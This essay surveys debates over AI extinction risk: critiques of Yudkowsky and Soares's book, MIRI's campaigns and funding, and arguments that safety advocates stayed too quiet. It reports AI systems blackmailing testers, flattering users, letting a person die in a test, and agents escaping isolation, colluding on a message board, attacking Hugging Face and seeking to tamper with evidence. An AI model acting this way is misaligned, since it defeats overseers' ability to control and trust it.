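These endorsers did not all accept the book's conclusion. Jon Wolfsthal, who once advised a US president on national security, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, was "skeptical" that current AI development would lead to extinction, but he admitted that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His endorsement counts somewhat against Duleba's view that strong laws depend on convincing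 politicians of the extinction risk, since Shanahan doubted that risk and still wanted precautions, though he didn't say he would support a halt.

MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarised. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called the book the scariest of the year. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) pointed out that many predictions of disaster have been wrong, including Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But it added that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the Sable story in a video. The video's companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, directs viewers to criticism by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith as well as to MIRI's own material.

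### Do trained AIs have alien goals?

The harshest detailed criticism came from the founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. The book's main chapter on goals contains an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no empirical research.

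The book's online supplement lists real cases. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to let a person die in a test scenario, and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect such cases if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are thoroughly human, and that such behaviour is rare.

They seem right that these examples aren't very alien, but the book's argument doesn't depend on their being alien. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because that person would want things other people don't. Still, if AIs pick up human motives from human writing, they may also pick up some concern for people, which would make extinction less certain than the book's title suggests.

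The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows about its goals. According to the supplement, a chatbot's friendliness shows little, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anyone's kindness this way. In their example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

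The comparison isn't quite fair, since people know a lot about their coworkers' motives and nobody has trained a coworker to seem harmless. It can also be reasonable to give more weight to bad behaviour than to good, since an employer learns more about a cashier from one theft than from a hundred honest days. But anyone who reasons this way should say in advance how much bad behaviour to expect, and Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain the evidence only after it arrives.

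The comparison with evolution also has problems. Evolution can change only genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas the usual training algorithm directly adjusts every number in an AI. Barnett and colleagues therefore think training is more like raising a child. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably think so too. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. These are good reasons to expect more control over an AI than evolution had over humans, but they don't show that the control is good enough, because trainers can correct only the faults they notice.

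In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier objects that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would write AI by hand. His argument then was that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. If that argument still works, Collier writes, it hardly matters that modern AI is grown. She also accuses the book of using facts about current AI only when they help its case. For example, it mentions "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage in 2023, but not that developers have since made such hostility extremely rare.

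Collier herself worries about superintelligence. She hasn't shown that the authors are wrong, since a new argument can support their conclusion even if the original one no longer does. But she gives readers a reason to ask what evidence could change the authors' minds.

### Is there only one try?

All three reviews question the claim that engineers will get only one try. Barnett and colleagues point out that there are many stages between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through similar stages, when people could notice and correct problems. They add that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the faults that appeared.

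The supplement answers with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. In the story, whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly matters little, because once mature, they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." The authors also compare safety tests on weaker AIs to tests of a spacecraft on Earth, which can't guarantee that it will survive near Mars. Kraus thinks they never explain why they expect such a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone.

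Collier thinks the book's argument relies on a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it. The book devotes only two sentences of its introduction to the idea. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees. MIRI does expect one, or something close to it. Bensinger and colleagues write that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence.

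Yudkowsky is right that, however slowly AI improves, people will at some stage face the first system that could kill everyone, and they can't learn from a failure there. But speed affects how much their earlier experience will help. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one have a better chance of working on the next. The danger would remain if progress were slow, but it would be much harder to be nearly certain of disaster.

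Kraus is also hopeful because AI could help people solve alignment. The authors reply that an AI that could solve it on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds the second claim rather bold. He doesn't think anyone can yet rule out an AI that is clever enough to produce useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

### Would it win, and would nobody notice?

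Kraus argues that even a hostile superintelligence might fail, because each obstacle Sable overcomes in the story is also a place where people could stop a real AI. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI systems could watch the more capable ones for signs of a plot. He also doubts that an AI only somewhat smarter than people could quickly invent microscopic self-replicating factories.

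Billions of other AI agents might also be around to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to cooperate with one another instead of defending humans, because nobody will know how to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus replies that alignment might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that even imperfect alignment could prevent widespread collusion.

Kraus finds the people in the story less believable than the machine. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it without question. When it launches cyberattacks, intelligence agencies blame human hackers. Kraus expects the years before superintelligence to bring visible trouble that could alarm the public and push governments to act. The supplement's answer is that "humanity isn't great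 at responding to shocks". That may be true, but MIRI's campaign depends on people responding well to a warning.

### Staff and money

MIRI had to build a public communications team before it could run a campaign. In early 2024 the team was Rob Bensinger and Duleba, and it hired three more people by the end of April. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe describes a difficult first year. Everyone at MIRI agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but they disagreed about how audiences think. The senior staff had spent years watching clever people misunderstand their arguments, while some of the new writers were used to explaining hard ideas to a wider public. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

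By spring 2024, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major reason the team was finishing so little. A new website planned for that year launched in early 2025. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published, and Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would rather publish in time than wait until it was fully satisfied. Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of 2024 to work with Yudkowsky. A year later the team had about seven full-time members, including both of the book's authors.

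MIRI's spending grew little after it turned to advocacy, but it used the money differently. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. From 2019 to 2024, its yearly spending had ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, with the peak in 2020, before the change of strategy. Its middle estimate for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which was now mostly on governance.

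MIRI reported that the cost of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded" any income, and said the book was meant to raise an alarm.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant that would match the first donations. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured the whole grant and brought the total to about $3.4 million, a little over half the target.

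MIRI had said beforehand that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support communications and governance. The result suggests that many did not, although donors may also have lost the habit of giving after six years without an appeal. The shortfall wasn't an emergency, because MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve even if it raised nothing. By mid-2026 it had received further donations that it said would allow "bigger, bolder plans".

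### A year later

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed events since the book's publication on its first anniversary. In January, Congressman Brad Sherman had held up the book in the chamber. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could now do programming work that took people hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had Mythos, a model that Yudkowsky and his coauthors thought could hack as well as a nation state. In May agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies.

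One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to a Reuters report summarised on *Do not accept*, the website of a later MIRI campaign, about 1,200 agents were in a test that should have isolated them from each other and the internet. They set up their own message board, and around 700 joined the attack. One in five showed an interest in tampering with evidence.

In an interview reported by Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares said the incident gave him hope because it had shown parts of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm. He had also come to expect that a real escaped AI would move faster than Sable does in the book. He put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%.

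The incident supports both sides of the argument about the book. Hundreds of agents cooperated against their makers' wishes, as Yudkowsky and Soares had said they might. But the agents failed to hide what they had done, and people had a chance to learn from it before any AI could win, as the critics had predicted. How well people used that chance is less clear. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI only began to admit what had happened at the end of July, and that outsiders did not learn how serious it was until August.

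In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of leaving. Soares later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him. That month the news site Zeteo published Soares's essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) and announced a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx for the next day.

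MIRI opened its next newsletter, "Meeting the moment", by saying that the global conversation on AI had begun. It cited Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. MIRI had not directly caused any of these, although it may have helped people understand them. People were much more alarmed than they ever are in the Sable story, which counts in favour of Kraus's objection to the story.

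MIRI had also become less dependent on Yudkowsky, as Duleba had wanted. Soares spoke at Harvard, joined a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and appeared at a meeting of chief executives. Bourgon went on Fox News. Yudkowsky remained the best known of the three, and the New York Times called him "AI's prophet of doom" around the time of the book.

### News and advertising

At the end of 2025 MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people use what it already had. But by the following summer it was running AI StopWatch, a service that publishes AI news, commentary and a podcast every day. MIRI called it an experiment and warned long-time readers that it would cover more than extinction. The writers also comment on jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content, hoping that people who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider MIRI's view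 of the long-term danger.

This is close to the gradual approach that Soares had said there was probably no time for. MIRI can fairly answer that his charge of dishonesty doesn't apply, because StopWatch's writers give their honest opinions and don't hide what worries them most. But MIRI seems to have accepted that some readers need to start with a more familiar subject.

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, "Do Not Accept", with the creative agency Don't Panic. It planned to show a film in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. According to the site, visitors have accepted that AIs are already escaping control, that companies don't understand how their AIs work and keep breaking their safety promises, that all this "will very likely kill everyone", and that nobody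 can stop because someone else might build it first. MIRI then asks visitors to refuse these terms by adding their names.

The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, thought the campaign would persuade few people who didn't already know the subject. rcc complained that neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the film presented it as a threat to everything people love without explaining why. In rcc's view, the film makes viewers feel that human extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, but doesn't connect extinction to the superintelligence they are asked to oppose. rcc also doubted that viewers would visit a website just to hear the argument.

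Other users defended the film. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments, and that films such as *The Terminator* have already made the idea of murderous AI familiar. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that very few people care. rcc agreed that emotion could work, but said the average person knows AI mainly through bad helpdesk chatbots and finds a link with *The Terminator* far-fetched.

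The criticism applies more to the film than to the website. The site describes the attack on Hugging Face, explains that developers train AI in a process more like animal breeding than programming, and lists promises that companies have broken. To support the claim about extinction, though, it first cites the authority of others, beginning with the one-sentence statement of 2023. A visitor may still need the book for the argument that an AI nobody controls would go on to kill everyone.

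Duleba had planned for MIRI's website and book to supply the detail, so the film doesn't have to make the whole case. She had also left grassroots campaigning to other groups, but by 2026 MIRI was collecting names, telling readers about a protest march in San Francisco, and asking them to press their representatives for a halt.

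## The view that staying quiet was a mistake

MIRI's leaders explained their turn to politics as a response to new evidence, which implies that the old strategy was reasonable until about 2023. Other people in AI safety think it was a mistake from the start. They make three different accusations:

- The community overlooked the obvious remedy of asking governments to forbid dangerous AI.
- It misjudged how officials and the public would react to a warning.
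- It misled people by softening its views.

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a group may have been honest about the danger without ever considering a ban, or it may have hidden its fears and still been right that voters didn't want to hear them.

### The remedy nobody discussed

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) three weeks after ChatGPT came out, before it was clear how the public would respond. She complained that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down, though many agreed that nobody should deliberately speed it up.

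She told the history as an imaginary dialogue. Some people propose to prevent disaster by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI. After fifteen years of work, they find it too hard and give up. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate that many people.

Grace's main objection was that researchers responded to enormous obstacles in alignment by working extremely hard, but treated obstacles in politics as a reason to stop thinking. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have noticed the difficulties and given up.

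She was criticising her own community, or at least her corner of it in Berkeley. Her first guess was that people should probably try to bring about a slowdown, though she didn't claim to know that it would work. She mainly wanted them to consider the idea properly before rejecting it.

She had collected many reasons for not trying and thought most of them were weak. One was that the world never gives up a valuable technology, but she answered that it often does. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years, although the infection kills some 500,000 people a year. Countries with little in common have all avoided cloning humans. These cases show that people sometimes forgo a technology despite economic pressure to develop it, though few of the technologies on her list promised as much money or power as AI does.

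Others, like Yudkowsky in 2001, feared that ignorant officials would write bad rules. Grace replied that slowing something down takes far less understanding than making it work well, and that clumsy regulation slows whole industries all the time. That is a good answer if the aim is delay, but a worse one if the rules hold back careful developers and miss reckless ones.

People also worried about betraying AI researchers, many of whom were their friends. Grace pointed out that many of those researchers thought AI was dangerous too, and that none of them had a moral right to endanger everyone else. Even if a campaign by the safety community counted as a betrayal, somebody outside the community could run one.

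### Is there really a race?

Grace gave most space to the fear that whoever slows down will lose an arms race. She examined it with a game in which two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 units. When that chance is 50%, one player's average results are:

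| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

The player does best by copying the rival. If the rival builds, the player loses less by building too. If the rival holds back, the player does better by holding back, so two players who expect restraint from each other have no reason to cheat.

On these payoffs, building is always better when the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is always better when it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, and noted that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research project. If a catastrophe meant losing 1,000 units instead of 10, a 1% chance of it would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

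The game is a good reply to the claim that a race is inevitable, but it assumes that both players know how dangerous AI is. A company or government that thinks the danger is negligible will build AI no matter what its rival does. Mutual restraint therefore depends on persuading the people in charge of the danger, which much of the safety community thought was impossible.

### The "Big Stupid"

In *Our current big stupid*, a 2024 post, the LessWrong user robo was ruder than Grace. robo wrote that from 2013 to 2023 the community's answer to how to stop people building dangerous AI was to research how to build AI, and that the community regarded asking governments for a ban as "gauche". robo, who wrote as a member of the community, thought it was still making the same mistake, since almost every LessWrong post on AI analysed the technology rather than how a government with public support could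 stop it.

One reader fairly objected that the research had been about how to build *friendly* AI, which would have solved the problem even if the world never learned to cooperate. Yudkowsky also considered a ban in 2001 and again in 2008 and gave reasons for rejecting it, so it is wrong to say that everyone overlooked the idea.

Grace's complaint about double standards is more convincing. Yudkowsky's fear of a lone hacker became a much weaker reason to reject a ban as AI came to need huge data centres. He and his colleagues revised their technical plans several times in those years, but they don't seem to have given the political option the same attention until they had run out of technical ones.

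### Misjudging officials and the public

Grace also doubted that ordinary people were hard to convince. Before the pandemic she often talked to Uber drivers about the danger from AI, and she couldn't remember having trouble discussing it with a stranger. A makeup artist once gave her a long speech on the subject. She suspected that the sceptics who couldn't be persuaded were mostly intellectuals in the same social circles as the people giving the warnings, especially on Twitter.

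Some people have since admitted that they misjudged governments. In spring 2026 a LessWrong user published an essay called *Today might be my last birthday*. The user had ignored governments, believing they could not be "sufficiently sane" to stop a race to superintelligence, but no longer thought so. The user credits this change to the 2023 statement on extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak freely, and the endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and also mentions that Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress, was working on the problem.

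The user openly changed their mind but did not quite admit to having been wrong. Every event on the list happened in 2023 or later, and the user wrote that it is "now" possible to get some officials to listen. Governments may have been as unwilling to listen in 2019 as the user then believed.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to brief lawmakers directly about extinction, blames other people for the restraint. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, many policy experts had warned that the group could not raise superintelligence, extinction or binding regulation with politicians, and some advised it to stick to current issues. He now thinks they were wrong, because 112 British lawmakers backed the campaign in little more than a year. In his experience, most politicians have never heard the argument, rather than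 heard and rejected it.

Alfour admits that ControlAI began in the way he now criticises. To get funding, it ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him the deepfake campaign was misleading because it made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are. Alfour denied this.

The experts advised Alfour after ChatGPT had changed how people discussed AI, so his evidence has little bearing on the earlier years of restraint. It does suggest that, after conditions changed, some specialists still trusted an old estimate of what politicians would tolerate.

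A comment in the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* helps explain how such an estimate could last. The organiser of a volunteer project that explains AI safety to beginners wrote that the community's thinkers had "very little faith" in public debate and had sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. If that is right, the community's pessimism prevented the outreach that could have corrected it.

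### Did people lie?

The accusation of dishonesty is the most serious of the three. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Alfour made it in October 2023 in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023). Many people they had talked to about a pause said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but wasn't feasible. These people reasoned that anyone who asked for it would look extreme and lose influence over feasible measures, so it was better to be tactical without ever stating an outright falsehood.

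Leahy and Alfour called this silence lying. They said people lie if they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. They said those who do it to gain influence are lying for personal gain.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to build more powerful models only while its safety measures meet certain conditions. They thought many of its supporters privately believed that a saner world would stop building such models altogether. They singled out Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), for "the loudest silence". They also criticised Open Philanthropy and the heads of AI companies, but not themselves.

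They also described the practical damage of staying quiet. When they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had presented a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Each person who kept quiet made the demand look more eccentric and made it harder for the next person to speak up.

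Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if everyone could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. The accusation against him looks weak, because his critics were able to use his own words to advertise the danger. That same month, a truck belonging to a group then called Control AI, which was campaigning against responsible scaling, circled Parliament Square in London playing a video of Christiano putting the overall chance of doom at 50%.

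The truck also embarrassed Christiano's accusers. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, pointed out that Control AI's website named nobody, and its owners then identified Andrea Miotti of Conjecture as the director. Anonymity is not lying, but it fit poorly with a demand that everyone speak openly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Leahy and Alfour had misunderstood the views of the people they criticized. Many of those people expected policies short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. Others doubted that pausing the training of large models would help much, and thought a useful pause would have to stop most production of advanced chips. People with such views who recommend responsible scaling are saying what they think.

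On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared the dispute to a campaign for a higher minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. By the same reasoning, a researcher who prefers a halt may ask for safety standards, but should not let a politician believe that the standards are enough.

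In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour complained that readers had defended themselves by arguing that lies of omission aren't lies. But several critics accepted part of his case. Greenblatt agreed that it is "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power. A former Conjecture employee, writing in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, disliked the words "lying" and "cowardice" but agreed that people who hold back their beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. Since moving to Washington, the same person had become more sympathetic to those who work with government.

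That shared point is the strongest part of the accusation, and it holds even if nobody lied. If a hundred people each decide that speaking candidly isn't worth the personal consequences, each decision may be reasonable, but together they leave the public with a false picture of what experts think.

### Courage and complicity

Soares made a gentler version of the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he wrote shortly before his book came out. He accused people of cowardice rather than lying. His complaint was that they left out their real fears, not that they spoke too politely. He thought the problem was worst in Washington.

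His main example was SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters, some of whom were friends, to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because even a mild bill had proved slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the bill had failed because it was mild. He thought politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, since people who expected AI to kill everyone would have asked for much more than annual reports.

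Soares acknowledged that the veto fits both explanations, but he thought the reception of his book was better evidence. He and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five gave strong praise. The drafter admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. Soares put this caveat, which considerably limits his argument, in a footnote.

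He faults only other people, and says he had been urging them to speak up for a few years. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, also blames himself. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) says the alignment community was too frightened of powerful people to criticise AI companies in public. While writing the essay, he reread an old post on this subject and found that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been.

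Ngo regrets the silence towards companies, but this hasn't led him to advocate lobbying. He lists "trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously" among the community's current mistakes. A reply on LessWrong, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, disagrees and treats government as one of the few ways to restrain a company like xAI, which safety researchers have little influence over. Its author also doubts that the community ever had enough power to hold the companies' leaders to account.

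Readers of an earlier essay in Ngo's series had disagreed in a similar way. One thought it was unclear whether anyone had made a mistake, because there may have been no better option. Another thought the right conduct had always been obvious, and that a five-year-old could have told the community to say true things and not "strategically hide your views".

### Would anyone have listened in 2016?

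If someone misled people in 2016, the lack of public interest at the time is a poor excuse. But critics who say the community should have campaigned for a ban need a reason to think an earlier campaign would have achieved something. The public's reaction in 2023 isn't such a reason, because it came after ChatGPT.

One of robo's readers wrote that before ChatGPT hardly anybody expected general AI soon, if they thought about it at all, so politicians had no reason to care. A contributor to the 2023 discussion of unpreparedness similarly wrote that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered far more to the average person than AI, and that nothing suggested this would suddenly change.

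Grace's conversations with drivers are the best evidence on the other side, since they took place before the pandemic. The person who started the 2023 discussion had a similar experience. Almost everyone they talked to found it obvious, from films such as *The Terminator*, that nobody should build a godlike AI. The poster thought the community had been too condescending to use this advantage.

But this kind of agreement was old and had never stopped anything. Another participant quoted the novelist Bruce Sterling, who said that a thousand novels and films had warned about killer robots for decades and had "scarcely slowed anybody down". People can agree that something would be terrible and still do nothing about it because it seems far away. ChatGPT probably changed how close the danger seemed more than how bad it sounded. If so, Grace was right that people were easy to persuade, but persuading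 them would not have changed much, as her critics argued.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attracted a great deal of attention and famous supporters in 2014, but no government restricted AI research as a result. This is only a partial test of whether earlier advocacy would have worked, because Bostrom wasn't campaigning for a ban. Still, MIRI was a small nonprofit and would probably have done no better in 2016.

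The case for starting earlier is stronger for dates closer to ChatGPT's release. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in the 2023 discussion that he had anticipated the change in 2022. Language models were improving so fast that he expected Google to start treating them as a threat to its search engine. He also noticed at a rich person's party that well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. He cut back his technical research and spent the time on outreach and introductory material.

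### What could have been ready

Earlier work could still have been useful in 2023, even if no one was listening when it was done. It might have left draft laws, trained advocates and officials who already knew whom to call. robo thought the community was unprepared when the public turned out to be receptive. Alfour wrote that the community was "10 years too late" in informing the public and the elites, who were hearing about extinction without any groundwork in place.

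This argument is better than the claim that a ban was achievable in 2016, because it holds even if few people would have listened early on. There only had to be a fair chance that people would listen one day, and preparing had to take few enough resources to be worth the risk.

MIRI's lack of preparation slowed its progress after 2023. The draft treaty came out two and a half years after Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium, and in the meantime MIRI had to build teams for communications and governance. It could have done a lot of this in 2019. A tenth of its 2020 budget was about $740,000, enough to employ perhaps four or five people. Other groups, though, would have had to find funders willing to pay for advocacy, and there were few.

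Nobody can show that a finished treaty would have changed what governments did in 2023, but Hendrycks's example suggests that even a year's head start helps. In May 2023 his organisation published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Almost three years later, Alfour still used it more than any other piece of evidence when briefing lawmakers.

Several people in the 2023 discussion defended the community. One denied that it had been unprepared, and credited twenty years of groundwork for the sympathetic press coverage, the prominent signatories and the British government's spending on AI safety. This person wrote that the lack of momentum towards strict treaties looked like utter failure only from Yudkowsky's perspective, which most of the community didn't share. Others listed people who had prepared, such as Jason Matheny, who helped lead work on a US national AI strategy in 2016 and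 founded a policy centre at Georgetown. So the community had some trusted contacts by 2023, but it didn't have a worked-out plan for a halt.

Another participant accused the critics of hindsight, since the community might have prepared for many futures that never happened. Nobody in 2016 could have known the timing, but Carrick Flynn's 2017 warning about a narrow window shows that at least one leading strategist had seen the general problem. Someone who appears to be Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, conceded part of the point. He had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people became convinced. If he had foreseen such a sudden change, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready.

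Some preparations also last longer than others. One defender noted that policy demands and the arguments against them go out of date every couple of years. A bill from 2016 might have regulated the wrong thing, because many people still thought AI depended more on clever software than on computing power. But experienced advocates and good relations with officials would have stayed useful however the technology developed.

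Poor preparation can also make a warning dangerous. In 2026, after a violent attack by someone who feared AI, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because a technical community had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. This supports organising earlier, but not speaking bluntly to the public before frightened people have anything to join.

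robo wanted the community to learn the lesson before its next opportunity. The post imagines a time when 40% of people believe that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing its jobs every month. With that much support, robo thought, the United States could control the manufacture of AI chips as strictly as it controls uranium enrichment. Somebody would first have to work out which factories and suppliers matter, and which of them lie in countries that the United States can't pressure on its own.

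## How funders judge their own caution

Donors affect how openly a campaign can speak, as ControlAI's early work on deepfakes showed. Most AI safety groups rely on a few large donors, so those donors' views on politics matter to the whole field.

### Who pays for AI safety

The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has funded AI safety work since 2015, mostly with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors supplied only about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, according to its chief executive's review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they supplied more than $200 million in 2025.

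The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. In 2025 it asked twelve "recommenders" to estimate how much good each applicant would do with more money, and combined their answers with Tallinn's. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the round's expected total at $34.92 million and listed projects that other donors might want to support with additional money. About 86% of the round's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*.

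The table combines these figures with those in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 update from Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking, and in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public list of donors.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and training people for the field) | $168m | $351m | over $1bn |
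| Longview Philanthropy | – | $60m | $350m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $0 | $250m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | – | $35m | – |

The bulletin gives a higher 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million in 226 grants, presumably because it counts more kinds of work. By that figure, Coefficient Giving provided roughly three-quarters of the AI safety money that the funders in the table gave in 2025, so a group it turns down has few other sources of funding.

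None of these totals shows how much went to advocacy. In 2025, a former employee of one advocacy group guessed that about $20 million of some $800 million a year went to groups that lobby directly. The guess is very rough, since funders don't publish all their grants and may be especially unlikely to publish political ones. The employee thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

### What Open Philanthropy regrets

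Open Philanthropy's leaders have admitted that they were too slow to spend money and hire people, but not that they were wrong to be cautious about politics.

In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) listed "hiring more aggressively" for work on global catastrophic risks among the year's lessons. A year later, he thought Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, should have expanded that work earlier. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and its past grants for technical research had produced disappointing results. He thought it had also been slow to see that better AI was making such research more useful by letting researchers test in real systems what they had previously only predicted. He had a similar regret about information security (for example, preventing the theft of AI models), where no one had clearly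 been in charge.

Berger called the policy progress of 2024 disappointing and said he had not foreseen how strongly opponents of AI safety rules would organise. His main worry about politics was that "avoidable oversteps" by safety advocates might have contributed to the backlash. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's review, he gave two examples. The first version of California's SB 1047 seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. Safety advocates had also made enemies of supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although such models had been useful for safety research.

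Soares concluded the opposite, that SB 1047 failed because it was too mild. Both explanations can be partly right, since Berger was describing what provoked the bill's opponents and Soares was describing why it didn't inspire potential supporters. But they lead to different advice about the next bill.

Berger also asked whether the safety community could realistically have prepared better for a more hostile political climate. This was the closest he came to the complaint that the community had done too little politically. He didn't say what the preparation should have been or whether Open Philanthropy should have paid for it. He praised Karnofsky's 2016 forecast about AI, and the spending that followed it, as "very prescient", but didn't return to Karnofsky's warning that publicity could lead to bad regulation.

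In 2024 Open Philanthropy was funding work on national policy, international coordination and companies' own safety rules. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had become one of its leading staff on AI governance. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), an essay by the advocate Jason Green-Lowe, reports that in 2021 Muehlhauser still thought it was unclear whether speeding up AI was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. His earlier uncertainty helps explain why a funder might pay people to study AI policy before paying anyone to campaign for it. Flynn had given the same reason in 2017 for holding back.

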